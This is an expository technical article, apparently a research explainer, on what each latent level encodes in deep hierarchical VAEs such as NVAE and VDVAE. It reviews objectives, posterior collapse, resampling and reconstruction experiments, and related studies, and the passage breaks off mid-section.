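# What each level encodes in very deep hierarchical VAEs such as NVAE and VDVAE

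## How a deep hierarchical VAE builds an image, and how its levels can be tested

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to generate data, most often images, from latent variables. These are numbers that don't appear in the data; the model infers them from an existing image or samples them to make a new one. A hierarchical VAE divides its latent variables into ordered groups and produces them one group at a time, each conditioned on the groups above it. Two 2020 papers made this design much deeper. *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) introduced a model from NVIDIA with 36 groups for its face images. *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) introduced a model from OpenAI, usually called VDVAE, with up to 78 groups. In both models, the groups are arranged on grids that are small at the top of the hierarchy and get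 larger towards the bottom.

Sampling experiments with these models suggest that the top groups determine the general look of a face and the lower groups fill in local detail. This could mean that the top groups encode concepts such as identity or pose. But the top groups also have the coarsest grids, so each level could instead encode whatever varies at its own spatial scale, and many of the pictures would look the same. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the model computes at each level, which depends on its training objective.

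### The objective

A VAE with a single set of latent variables generates an image in two steps. It draws latent variables z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and a decoder network turns them into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Training should make real images probable, but the probability of an image x is an integral over every z that might have produced it, and for a neural decoder nobody can compute that integral. The VAE therefore adds an encoder network, which looks at x and returns an approximate posterior q(z|x), a guess at which latent variables produced it. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, gives the derivation: multiply and divide by q inside the integral, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. The result is a lower bound that the two networks can maximise together:

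$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The term on the left of the minus sign rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the encoder's posterior departs from the prior, and it penalizes the information that the latent variables carry about the image. For one latent variable with a standard normal prior and a normal posterior of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). If the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, the divergence is zero and the variable carries no information. If it returns mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for a certain image, the divergence is about 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. These models are usually scored in bits per dimension, which is the whole negated bound converted to bits and divided by the number of pixel values, so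 lower is better.

The decoders in NVAE and VDVAE treat pixels as independent given the latent variables. Any agreement between distant pixels, such as the uniform skin tone and left-right symmetry that Vahdat and Kautz mention, must therefore come from latent variables somewhere in the hierarchy.

### From one set of latent variables to many groups

In the hierarchical form, numbering the groups from the top, both the prior and the approximate posterior become products of conditional distributions:

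$$p(z)=\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(z_l \mid z_{\lt l}), \qquad q(z|x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L} q(z_l \mid z_{\lt l},\,x)$$

Here $z_{\lt l}$ stands for all the groups above group l. Within a group the variables are independent given those above, so the model can sample the whole group at once. The objective becomes the reconstruction term minus one KL term per group:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{\lt l}|x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_l \mid z_{\lt l},x)\,\|\,p(z_l \mid z_{\lt l}))\big]$$

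The encoder and the generator both go through the groups from top to bottom. An encoder could instead infer the bottom group from the image first and then work upward. Xiao and Bamler (2023), in *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*, point out that a model with such an encoder can map an image to its lowest group and straight back to pixels without using the upper groups, even though the KL term still includes them. Top-down inference comes from *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016), where the posterior is a weighted average of an estimate from the image and an estimate from the prior, which the groups above have already set. The more certain estimate gets more weight. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) presents this top-down order as the one that modern hierarchical VAEs use.

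### One face through the network

The appendix to *NVAE* (2020) lists the grids and groups the model uses for 256×256 photographs from CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, with 20 numbers in each grid cell of each group. The remaining columns are calculated by multiplying these values.

| Grid | Pixels under one cell | Groups | Latent variables | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 32×32 | 4 | 5,120 | 0.09% |
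| 16×16 | 16×16 | 4 | 20,480 | 0.3% |
| 32×32 | 8×8 | 4 | 81,920 | 1.4% |
| 64×64 | 4×4 | 8 | 655,360 | 10.9% |
| 128×128 | 2×2 | 16 | 5,242,880 | 87.3% |

In total, the model has about six million latent variables for an image of 196,608 pixel values, or roughly thirty for each pixel value. All the groups with the same grid size make up one scale.

In the bottom-up pass, a deterministic convolutional network shrinks the photograph step by step and keeps a set of features at every grid size. The top-down pass then starts from a learned 8×8 array that is the same for every photograph. The encoder infers the first group from the coarsest bottom-up features and draws a sample. The network combines the sample with its running array of features and processes the result to compute the second group's prior, a mean and a standard deviation for each of 1,280 variables. The encoder then uses the bottom-up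 features at that grid size to correct this prior into a posterior. The network adds a sample from the posterior to the running features and moves on to the third group. After four groups, the grid doubles in width and height. Once all 36 groups have values, the last layers turn the accumulated features into a distribution over pixel values.

To generate a new face, the model skips the bottom-up pass and samples every group of latent variables from its prior. It uses the same top-down network to reconstruct a photograph, so it can also take some groups from a photograph and sample the rest.

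NVAE defines the posterior as an explicit correction to the prior. If the prior for a variable has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the posterior has mean μ + Δμ and standard deviation σ·Δσ, and the KL divergence between them is ½(Δμ²/σ² + Δσ² − log Δσ² − 1). When the encoder makes no correction to a variable for a given image, Δμ is 0 and Δσ is 1, so the KL divergence for that variable is 0.

VDVAE follows the same scheme with simpler parts. NVAE relies on depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately and so can cover a wide area with little computation), batch normalisation, a penalty that keeps the networks smooth, and in some versions an extra transformation that makes the posterior more flexible. Child simplified the design to ordinary convolutions and Gaussian layers, skipped the rare training updates with extreme gradients, and used the resources this freed to make the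 model deeper. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, VDVAE reached 2.87 bits per dimension with 45 groups and 39 million parameters, against 2.91 for NVAE with 30 groups and 131 million. VDVAE's ImageNet models start from a single cell, while NVAE's face models start from an 8×8 grid. For CIFAR-10, NVAE puts all 30 groups on one 16×16 grid, so a group's position in the order is unrelated to grid size in that model. More recently, *CNVAE* (2026) adapts NVAE to outlining anatomy in medical images, and *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* (2026) starts from the VDVAE architecture.

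### What a group's KL term measures

The appendix to NVAE describes each KL term as the amount of information encoded in its group. That is a fair shorthand, but the prior in each term already depends on the groups above, so the term measures only the information needed to correct the prediction made from those groups.

Suppose the top group of a face model encodes dark skin, and a variable far below it tracks the brightness of the left cheek. Given the top group, the prior for the cheek variable is already centred on a dark value, so the encoder barely has to shift it and the variable's KL term is close to zero. The variable adds nothing about skin tone to what the top group encodes, but someone who saw only that variable could still guess the skin tone well. Xiao and Bamler accordingly define each KL term as the expected increase in information at one step of refinement. They also show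 that a group's mutual information with the image is at most the sum of the KL terms from the top group down to and including its own. A lower group may therefore contain everything the upper groups transmitted, even if its own KL term is small.

Even as a measure of the information a group adds, the KL term is slightly too high. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary VAE's average KL term is the sum of two non-negative parts: the mutual information between the image and the latent variables, and the mismatch between the prior and the average of the posteriors over all images. The same split holds for each group if every term is conditioned on the groups above. The KL term therefore equals the added information only when there is no mismatch, and is otherwise larger.

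The size of a group's KL term also depends on how the model was trained. Early in training, NVAE reweights the KL terms so that a group with a small term is penalised less for using its variables. The stated aim is to equalise information across groups. Vahdat and Kautz find that most of the 30 groups in their CIFAR-10 model end up with similar KL values, but this is partly a result of the reweighting, even though it stops well before training ends.

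### Groups that carry nothing

Posterior collapse occurs when a group's posterior equals its prior for every image, which makes its KL term zero. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023) prove in *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* that a group in a hierarchy collapses exactly when it is independent of the image given the groups above it. A collapsed group can therefore still reflect information from those groups, but it adds no further information about the image. According to *BIVA* (2019), the top groups were usually the ones that collapsed in earlier hierarchical VAEs, and the top-down encoder reduced the problem without removing it.

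Architecture affects how many of the top layers carry information. Child trained several variants of a 73-layer network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels and plotted how KL accumulated from the top. With a learned upsampling layer between grids, the first 13 layers carried no information. Without the residual connections in the top-down path, the first 45 carried none. With upsampling that merely copies each cell into the larger grid, the early layers all contributed, and the loss was lowest. Child reports no collapse in any network that upsamples this way.

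Kuzina and Tomczak report less encouraging results, though from much smaller models. They trained four top-down VAEs of 4 to 10 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted a latent variable as active if its average posterior value varied noticeably from one test image to another. In a model with 490 latent variables, 38.3% were active. In one with 1,225, only 33.6% were, although the larger model fitted the data better. These results are compatible with Child's, because Child looked at whole layers rather than single variables, and a layer can carry information even when most of its variables are inactive.

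A level may have no visible effect because it has collapsed, so the KL terms need to be checked before the lack of effect is treated as evidence about detail or texture.

### Three interventions

An investigator can fix the upper groups of latent variables, down to some chosen level, and repeatedly sample everything below from the prior. Vahdat and Kautz did this with NVAE's scales. The fixed groups leave open any property that varies across the samples. If a property such as hair colour stays the same, the fixed groups are enough to determine it. The lower groups may still be able to change hair colour, because the prior may rarely produce the values that change it, even if the encoder would produce them for an unusual photograph. The experiment also doesn't show which of the fixed groups encode the property unless the investigator repeats it one level at a time.

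Partial reconstruction starts from a real photograph. The encoder supplies the upper groups, the prior supplies the rest, and the investigator compares the result with the original, as Child did with faces. The comparison shows how much information about the photograph the groups down to a given level contain. It can mislead because the prior can produce realistic faces without that information. Photographs in collections like CelebA HQ are aligned so that the eyes are nearly always in the same place, and a partial reconstruction will have two well-formed eyes there even if the upper groups contain nothing about eyes. A feature is evidence of what the upper groups encode only if it matches the original and differs between originals.

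The results of both experiments depend on temperature, a factor that shrinks the standard deviation of every prior during sampling. Vahdat and Kautz show faces sampled at 0.5 and 0.6, because lower temperatures tend to give better-looking but less varied images. Lower temperatures also keep the resampled groups close to their means. At temperature zero, the draws would all be identical, and the upper groups would seem to determine everything. A face that stays stable at low temperature is therefore weaker evidence that the upper groups determine it than one that stays stable at temperature 1.

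Latent swapping mixes two photographs, taking some levels from one and the rest from the other. If hair colour follows the donor of a certain level across many pairs, that level controls hair colour. This tests the influence of a middle or lower level more directly than either of the other experiments. However, the encoder inferred the donor's lower groups in the context of the donor's upper groups. Under a different face's upper groups, their values may be very improbable according to the prior, and a strange picture is then a result of the mismatch and little evidence of what the level encodes. The result also depends on whether the investigator transfers the values themselves or their offsets from the prior. NVAE and VDVAE are not trained on such mixtures. StyleGAN, a generator of a different family in which this sort of mixing became popular, avoids part of the difficulty because its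 training included mixtures of two codes, as Shirvani describes.

### Concepts or spatial scales

Surveys and teaching texts mostly treat the question of what each level encodes as settled. According to *MCMC* (2025), a set of course notes, higher layers capture more abstract features and lower layers more detailed ones. Shirvani writes of "big picture latents" that guide finer ones. Lai and colleagues describe "progressively finer levels of abstraction" and, shortly afterwards, coarse details followed by finer ones. These are different claims, because coarseness is a property of a pattern on a grid and abstraction is a property of what the pattern means.

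On the concept reading, a level holds factors that a person could name, such as age, pose or eyewear. For this reading to be meaningful, it should be possible to change a factor without changing others, the factor should be at the same level from one photograph to the next, and a classifier trained on labelled images should be able to predict the factor from that level. This does not require full disentanglement, in which each latent variable corresponds to only one factor. A level could encode eyewear across many variables and still qualify.

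The scale reading makes a much weaker claim, that a level encodes whatever varies at the spatial scale of its grid, whether or not it is meaningful. On this reading, the names people give to levels describe what tends to be large or small in photographs of faces. The objective is compatible with this. It contains a reconstruction term and a sum of KL terms, and as Xiao and Bamler remark, information theory separates relevant from redundant information only by quantity, not by what the information is about.

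Head pose and face shape can't show whether the levels hold concepts or spatial scales, because both are large and meaningful. A better test is an image with a small, meaningful feature and a large, unimportant one, such as a man in sunglasses in front of a wall that fades from light to dark. The sunglasses cover perhaps three or four cells of the 8×8 grid but matter a great deal to anyone describing the picture, while the fade reaches most of the grid's border cells and nobody would mention it. If the levels hold concepts, the sunglasses should be encoded near the top with the man's other attributes, so resampling everything below should never remove them, and swapping the top levels should carry them to another face. There would be no particular reason for the fade to be encoded there. If the levels hold spatial scales, the top should fix the fade but leave the sunglasses as a dark smudge,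 which becomes lenses in one sample and shadowed eye sockets in the next.

Sunglasses are an imperfect test because a dark band across the face is fairly coarse. Clear glasses or an earring would be stricter. But the architecture alone doesn't determine the outcome. The grid limits how finely NVAE's top groups can specify position without limiting what kinds of features they can encode. Each cell of the top scale holds 80 numbers across its four groups, and the layers below could in principle turn one of those numbers into a crisp pair of lenses.

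The KL terms also cannot show which level encodes an attribute such as sunglasses. VDVAE encodes a 256×256 face at 0.61 bits per dimension, or about 120,000 bits in all. If one person in twenty wears sunglasses, knowing whether a given person does provides only 0.29 bits on average, which is too little to see in a plot of KL per group.

That leaves interventions and labels, but the result of a test with labels can depend on the classifier. Xiao and Bamler trained 441 two-level VAEs on photographs of house numbers, varying how strongly training penalized information at each level, and then trained classifiers to predict the digit from one level or the other. With a flexible classifier, the upper level did better, at 77.6% in the best model against 59.3% for the lower. With a linear classifier, the order reversed, with 27.9% for the upper level and 49.8% for the lower.

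## NVAE: holding the upper scales fixed and resampling the rest

Vahdat and Kautz tested their CelebA HQ model by fixing its upper scales and resampling everything below, without using photographs or an encoder. The appendix to *NVAE* shows the results in a figure with five rows of generated faces. In the first row, the model samples every scale separately for each face. In the second, all the faces share the same values for the top scale, and the model samples the other four scales from the prior. Each later row shares one more scale, until only the lowest is resampled.

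Each row of the table gives the total number of the face model's latent variables that are held fixed. The last column follows Vahdat and Kautz's description of the faces.

| Scales held fixed | Latent variables fixed | Share of total | What still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | Everything |
| 8×8 | 5,120 | 0.09% | Eyes, hair colour, skin tone, face shape and finer detail |
| 8×8 and 16×16 | 25,600 | 0.4% | Mostly low-level detail |
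| 8×8 to 32×32 | 107,520 | 1.8% | Mostly low-level detail |
| 8×8 to 64×64 | 762,880 | 12.7% | Low-level detail, with slight shifts in hair colour |

Vahdat and Kautz conclude that the top scale holds most of the global structure and that the second scale modifies it. Their claim about the second scale depends on comparing the second and third rows. Four scales are resampled in the second row, and any of them could be changing the eyes or the skin tone. If these features become stable in the third row, fixing the 16×16 groups was enough to stabilize them. Only the last row resamples a single scale, so its shift in hair colour is the figure's most direct evidence of what one scale controls.

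That shift fits neither reading of the hierarchy well. If levels held concepts, one level should control hair colour, but at least two scales can change it. If each level held whatever varies at the spatial scale of its grid, the lowest scale, where a cell covers 2×2 pixels, should not affect the colour of a whole head of hair.

Most of the six million latent variables carry almost no information, so the tiny shares in the upper rows of the table are less remarkable than they look. NVAE encodes a CelebA HQ face at 0.70 bits per dimension, or about 138,000 bits. Even if the latent variables held all of those bits, they would average only 0.02 bits each. In a small 40-group version trained on CIFAR-10, Vahdat and Kautz counted a channel as active if its average KL was above 0.1, and found 53 active channels, little more than one per group. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative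 Modeling* (2024) criticises NVAE and VDVAE for overly redundant latent spaces, several orders of magnitude larger than the input. That overstates the size of the face model's latent space, which is about thirty times the input, but the activity counts support the criticism of redundancy.

### How the lowest scale can recolour hair

If the shade of each 2×2-pixel cell were sampled independently, the hair would look speckled. For the whole head of hair to become slightly redder, a few values must affect a large area.

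Vahdat and Kautz suggest that the large receptive field of the generator's cells makes this possible. A cell is a small stack of layers, and its receptive field is the area of the grid that can affect one position in its output. Each cell contains a 5×5 depthwise filter, which reaches two grid positions in every direction. Each group has two cells, so the effect of a value sampled in the first of the 16 groups at the lowest scale can spread about 60 positions before the last group, on a grid 128 positions wide. Later groups can then adjust to the change.

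The explanation is plausible, but the type of filter may matter less than the depth of the network. Vahdat and Kautz compare their stack with an ordinary one that has two 3×3 filters in succession, which together also reach two positions. On CIFAR-10, the generator with depthwise filters scored 3.07 bits per dimension and the ordinary one 3.11, but they did not repeat the resampling experiment with the ordinary one. NVAE's stacks also contain a squeeze-and-excitation layer, which averages each channel over the whole grid and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken channels everywhere, so even the lowest scale can directly produce a global change. Removing these layers worsened a small model's CIFAR-10 score from 3.16 to 3.22, so they help somewhat, though nobody has linked them to hair colour.

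### How far training sets the division

NVAE's early reweighting of the KL terms, or KL balancing, may have influenced this division. It lasts for the first 30% of training, about 90 of the 300 epochs for CelebA HQ, when the objective is in effect

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\sum_{l=1}^{L}\gamma_l\,\mathrm{KL}_l,\qquad \gamma_l\propto s_l\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_l$$

Here KL with subscript l is the KL term of group l, the bar marks its average over the current batch of images, and s is a factor for the group's size. The weight β rises from 0 to 1, so at first the model is penalized very little for storing information in its latent variables. The coefficients γ make this penalty smallest for the groups that store the least information. If one group has an average KL of 10 nats and another of the same size has 100, the penalty for each additional nat is ten times as large in the second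 group. Vahdat and Kautz added the size factor because it improved performance in models with several scales. After the warm-up, β and every γ equal 1, and the model trains on the ordinary bound.

Even with this procedure, one of the 30 groups in the CIFAR-10 model is still inactive. That model also has only one scale, so its nearly equal KL values don't show how information is divided between scales in the face model.

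In the remaining 70% of training, the ordinary objective may do little to undo whatever the warm-up imposed. Luhman and Luhman (2022), in *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality*, trained models with settings close to VDVAE's on CIFAR-10, with and without a target for each group's share of the total KL. Most of the information entered in the middle groups without targets, and in the last few groups with targets that grew about a hundredfold from the first group to the last. Both models scored 3.10 bits per dimension, so two very different divisions of information can fit the data equally well, and a division that NVAE settles into early could persist.

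The division affects the faces or objects that a model generates more than it affects the likelihood. In the same comparison, the targets lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 40.66 to 31.21. Luhman and Luhman argue that an image's structure accounts for only a few bits out of thousands, so a model trained for likelihood uses most of its groups for fine detail unless training directs it otherwise.

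The choice of prior can also move meaningful information between levels. In *Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator*, Cui, Wu and Han (2023) build an energy-based prior by adding a learned function at each layer that makes some combinations of latent variables more probable than they would be under the Gaussian prior. In *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023), classifiers trained on each layer's latent variables found semantic features mixed across the layers of a baseline with a Gaussian prior. With the energy-based prior, the top layer carried the most semantic information and the bottom layer the least. The baseline was not NVAE, but NVAE also uses Gaussian priors.

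The grids and the sampling order are more likely causes of the pattern in the face figure than KL balancing. The balancing coefficients depend on the amount of information in a group, not its content, so they cannot assign face shape to the top and skin texture to the bottom. Vahdat and Kautz chose the multi-scale arrangement to capture long-range correlations at the top. Balancing may still have influenced where the boundary between scales falls, for instance whether skin tone is set at the first scale or the second. The NVAE ablation experiments vary the normalisation, the network cells and the form of the posterior, but not the balancing. Retraining the face model without balancing and repeating the figure would show its effect.

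### Aligned faces

The evidence for the division is a single figure, judged by eye. The paper does not measure identity or any attribute, and it does not give the temperature for the samples. Elsewhere, it reports that re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics by sampling from the model 500 times makes generated faces more diverse at low temperatures. How much the faces in a row differ therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to what a scale encodes.

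Resampling from the prior may also understate what the lower scales contribute to a real photograph, because NVAE's prior matches its encoder poorly. Luhman and Luhman report a Fréchet inception distance of 2.67 for NVAE's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 training images and 51.71 for its samples from the prior.

Even with better measurements, the data would pose a problem, because CelebA HQ photographs are aligned, so a given cell of the 8×8 grid nearly always covers the same part of the face. Vahdat and Kautz used this alignment when checking that NVAE had not memorised its training set. They compared generated faces with training photographs pixel by pixel in a central crop, and noted that alignment let them compare eyes, noses and mouths this way.

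In the fixed-scale experiment, layout and identity are hard to separate because the photographs are aligned. Suppose two photographs show the same woman, but in one her face is 64 pixels further left, which is two cells on the top grid. A top scale that encoded her identity would have something in common between the two photographs, whereas one that encoded a coarse pattern of light and dark would hold two different patterns. Aligned photographs rarely differ in this way. The layout differences that remain, such as the outline of the hair, the width of the jaw and the angle of the head, are much of what makes faces look different from one another. If a row of faces keeps these features, an observer will say both that the layout is stable and that the faces look like the same person.

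### Later tests with measurements

*Learning Latent Space Hierarchical EBM Diffusion Models* (2024) contains a similar experiment on 256×256 CelebA HQ faces. Resampling the top layers changed gender and identity, and resampling lower layers changed low-level features. This adds evidence from another model, but it has the same two weaknesses, since it also relies on visual judgement and aligned faces.

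In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) added faint noise to a photograph of a face and passed it through an NVAE trained on CelebA. They chose the noise so that the encoder's posteriors for the top groups would match those of a second face. The altered photograph still looked like the first face, but its reconstruction had the second face's orientation, hairstyle and smile. They compared the images using a structural similarity score with a maximum of 1. When they matched only one top group, the reconstruction scored 0.51 against the second face and 0.25 against the first. With two groups the scores were 0.65 and 0.25, and with four they were 0.55 and 0.30.

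This is stronger evidence that the top groups control the general look of a face, because the input looked like the first face. The smile is notable because it covers a small part of the picture but means something to the viewer. However, a smile always appears in the same few cells in aligned photographs. The structural similarity score also doesn't measure identity, and there were only 45 altered photographs, made from 15 starting faces and three targets. When eight groups were matched, the result reversed, with a similarity of 0.42 to the second face and 0.46 to the first. This is probably because faint noise cannot match so many groups at once.

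In *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024) trained an NVAE with 24 groups at three scales on 64×64 CelebA faces, and a classifier to recognise 100 celebrities. For each photograph, they blended the encoder's values with freshly sampled ones, using a separate weight for each group, from 0 (photograph only) to 1 (sample only). They tried 512 random sets of weights. The classifier was more accurate when the weights rose from top to bottom, so that the blend kept the upper groups and replaced the lower ones. This ordering had a correlation of 0.607 with accuracy, so it accounts for roughly 37% of the variation.

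Serez and colleagues suppose that identity is spread over many levels, from coarse to fine, and one detail of their method supports this. When they increased the weights steadily down the hierarchy, they had to cap them at 0.7 because higher values badly damaged recognition of unaltered photographs. In a linear schedule over 24 groups, only the eight groups of the lowest scale would exceed 0.7 without the cap. The classifier therefore seems to have needed something from the lowest scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the top fixes identity and the bottom adds texture.

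Both findings need some caution. The blending was meant to remove adversarial noise, which consists of fine alterations designed to fool the classifier, so replacing the lower groups may have helped partly by discarding that noise. The damage at high weights may come from unnatural combinations of upper and lower values, or from the classifier relying on texture more than people do.

In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2025) trained a small NVAE on CIFAR-10, whose images are not aligned and show animals and vehicles in many positions. They divided its 24 groups into three sets from top to bottom. For each set, one network learned to shift the latent values while another tried to match each altered image to its original among other images. They stopped training when the matching was equally difficult for all three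 sets. The average shift needed to reach that difficulty was 0.04 for the top set, 0.96 for the middle and 1.18 for the bottom.

The top set is thus about 24 times as sensitive as the middle one, and alignment cannot explain the difference. The difference between the middle and bottom sets is much less certain. The size of a shift is a distance over all the values in a set, so it grows with the number of values. If the bottom set has the larger grid, as in NVAE's face models, its shift per variable could be smaller than the middle set's. The method also measures only how strongly a set affects the image, not what changes.

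In another experiment in the same paper, Serez and colleagues trained a network to recognise what pairs of generated images had in common, then tested how well its features classified real CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 60.75% when the pairs shared the top set and differed in the other two, and at most 59.61% when all three sets differed. Keeping the top set fixed should help if it holds the object's class, but it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

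More recently, *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) studied how well diffusion models can fit the latent variables at each scale of a public NVAE. Its set-up also suggests a way to test what the scales encode, which the experiment didn't examine. The NVAE had learned from 256×256 face photographs in FFHQ, but the experiment used 64×64 faces. The latent grids shrank with the image, from 8×8 to 2×2 at the top, so each top cell still covered 32×32 pixels. A smile in the smaller image is a quarter as wide in pixels. If scales encode patterns of a certain size, the information about the smile should move two scales down. If they encode concepts, it should stay at the same scale, provided the encoder can handle faces much smaller than those it learned from.

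## VDVAE: rebuilding a face from under one per cent of the latent variables

The NVAE figure shows which features stay the same when faces share their upper groups, but not how much of a particular photograph those groups contain. Child's partial reconstructions with VDVAE address this more directly. Child made them to check a theoretical claim about depth that is also relevant to what a level can encode.

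### An argument for depth

In 2020 the best likelihoods on images mostly belonged to autoregressive models, which generate a picture one pixel value at a time and condition each value on all those before it. Child observed that a hierarchical VAE can reproduce any such model if it has as many layers as the image has pixel values. Give each layer one latent variable. Let the encoder copy the first pixel value into the first variable, the second into the second and so on, and let the decoder copy them back. Both copying steps are certain, so their log probabilities are zero, and only the prior is left in the training bound:

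$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(z_i \mid z_{\lt i})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\lt i})$$

This is the autoregressive likelihood. The construction needs 3,072 layers for a 32×32 colour image, but the deepest earlier VAEs had only about 30. Child suggests this may be why they had performed worse than autoregressive models.

Layer 1,500 of such a VAE would encode a single colour value about halfway down the picture, which corresponds to neither a concept nor a spatial scale. The training objective allows this, so something other than the objective must produce the coarse-to-fine order.

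Child argues that a VAE with far fewer than 3,072 layers could model photographs well, because one layer can produce many variables at once if they are independent of each other given the variables above. For example, once the upper groups have fixed that the bottom half of a picture is lawn, the grass in the left corner no longer depends on the grass in the right corner, and a single layer can draw both. Photographs contain a lot of texture like this, so the model could settle the global features first and then fill in local detail in parallel. Photographs may also occupy a low-dimensional region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, which would further reduce the number of layers needed. Child also gives a proposition that an N-layer VAE can approximate any distribution over N latent variables, but notes that Gaussian layers restrict this in practice.

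To test depth separately from model size, Child trained a network of 48 blocks and 41 million parameters on 32×32 ImageNet photographs, then retrained it with runs of consecutive blocks that could not condition on one another's samples. This lowers the number of dependent layers without removing any parameters. The model scored 4.30 bits per dimension with 3 layers, 4.18 with 6, 4.06 with 12, 3.98 with 24 and 3.95 with 48. The last doubling improved the score by only 0.03. One would expect gains to shrink this far short of 3,072 layers if most of the detail can be generated in parallel.

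The full 78-layer model reached 3.80, slightly better than the 3.83 of the Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive model with about 1.5 times as many parameters. The Sparse Transformer, also autoregressive, still scored better than VDVAE on 64×64 ImageNet, with 3.44 against 3.52.

### Faces from the top of the hierarchy

The face model has 62 layers and 115 million parameters. Child trained it on 256×256 photographs from FFHQ, with each colour value rounded to one of 32 levels. Every layer has 16 latent variables in each grid cell. *Efficient-VDVAE* (Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam, 2022), which presents a lighter version of the model, lists how many layers VDVAE has on each grid. These add up to 66 rather than 62, apparently because the released code differs from Child's paper. The last two columns are calculated from that list.

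| Grid | Layers | Latent variables | Share of total from the top down to this grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 2 | 32 | 0.0007% |
| 4×4 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.02% |
| 8×8 | 5 | 5,120 | 0.14% |
| 16×16 | 10 | 40,960 | 1.05% |
| 32×32 | 22 | 360,448 | 9.1% |
| 64×64 | 14 | 917,504 | 29.6% |
| 128×128 | 8 | 2,097,152 | 76.5% |
| 256×256 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Child rebuilt faces by keeping the encoder's samples up to a given resolution and drawing the latent variables at all higher resolutions from the prior at low temperature. Child did this for a series of resolutions and showed the faces beside a plot of the cumulative share of latent variables. Child concludes that the first several low-resolution layers "almost wholly determine the global features" of the image, although they hold less than 1% of the latent variables. Judging by the table, those layers end at the 8×8 grid or somewhere within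 the 16×16 grid.

A small share of the variables can fix a picture's global features because those features are large, so the percentage is less surprising than it sounds. A 256×256 photograph shrunk to a 16×16 thumbnail has 768 colour values, or 0.4% of the original number. The thumbnail contains no concepts, but it still shows where the head is, which way the light falls, and whether the hair is dark or fair. The scale reading and the concept reading both predict the low figure, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

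Child also writes that the remaining variables appear to be spatially independent. The likelihood is better evidence for this than the faces. A model that generates 196,608 pixel values in 62 steps would have a poor likelihood if the details depended heavily on one another in ways the upper layers had not already determined. The faces cannot show independence, because the model draws the variables within a layer independently whether or not that suits the data.

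### What low temperature hides

Low temperature can greatly exaggerate the influence of the upper groups. Suppose a variable on the 32×32 grid turns brown hair black only when its value is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of its prior. At temperature 1, about one sample in fifteen reaches that threshold. At temperature 0.5 the spread is half as wide, which puts the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, and about one sample in 740 reaches it. At 0.1, effectively none do. Someone looking at a handful of faces sampled at 0.1 would conclude that the upper groups had fixed the hair colour, even though the same values of the lower variable would still change it.

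Low temperature also favours a match with the original photograph, because each lower group takes a value close to the most probable one given the groups above. Those values will tend to be right for a typical face, with even skin and two eyes of the same colour. A scar or a missing tooth would be a better test, because the model would be unlikely to produce one by default.

Child's low temperature was a reasonable choice for showing which images are likely given the upper groups. Sampling at temperature 1 would make the results hard to interpret for a different reason. Luhman and Luhman cite a result showing that a one-bit mismatch between a group's prior and the encoder's average posterior can put up to half of the prior's samples where the encoder never places an image. A distorted face at temperature 1 might therefore show only that the lower groups had drawn values the generator was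 not trained on. Child's unconditional faces at temperatures 1.0, 0.85 and 0.60 become more regular as the temperature falls. Drawing several samples for each photograph at each of these temperatures and scoring them with a face-recognition network would separate what the upper groups fix from the variation that low temperature suppresses.

### Pictures that are not aligned

FFHQ faces are aligned, like those in CelebA HQ, but Child also made partial reconstructions of ImageNet validation images, at 32×32 and 64×64 pixels. ImageNet covers a thousand categories and a dog may stand anywhere in the frame, so any layout a reconstruction shares with its original is much more likely to come from the encoder's upper groups. The shares of latent variables are similar to those for faces. In the 64×64 model, the grids up to 8×8 hold about 0.6%. But Child gives no scores for these reconstructions, and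 in a blurred image 32 pixels wide it is hard to tell whether the model has kept a dog or only a patch of the same colour. Other uses of the model may keep more of the latent variables. *FreqSelect* (2025) reconstructs pictures from brain scans with the first 31 layers, which hold about 6% of them.

Shu and Ermon (2022), in *Bit Prioritization in Variational Autoencoders via Progressive Coding*, measured how well the top levels of a VDVAE summarise an image. They trained VDVAEs on SVHN (photographed house numbers), 64×64 CelebA faces, and 64×64 photographs of bedrooms. They kept only the groups whose grids were at most an eighth as wide as the image, then trained a new decoder to predict the image from those groups with the smallest squared error. This method needs no temperature because nothing is sampled from the prior, so the error depends only on what the encoder put into the top groups.

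They then trained a second model for comparison, optimising its encoder, prior and decoder only to minimise the squared error. Its top groups could use no more information than the first model's.

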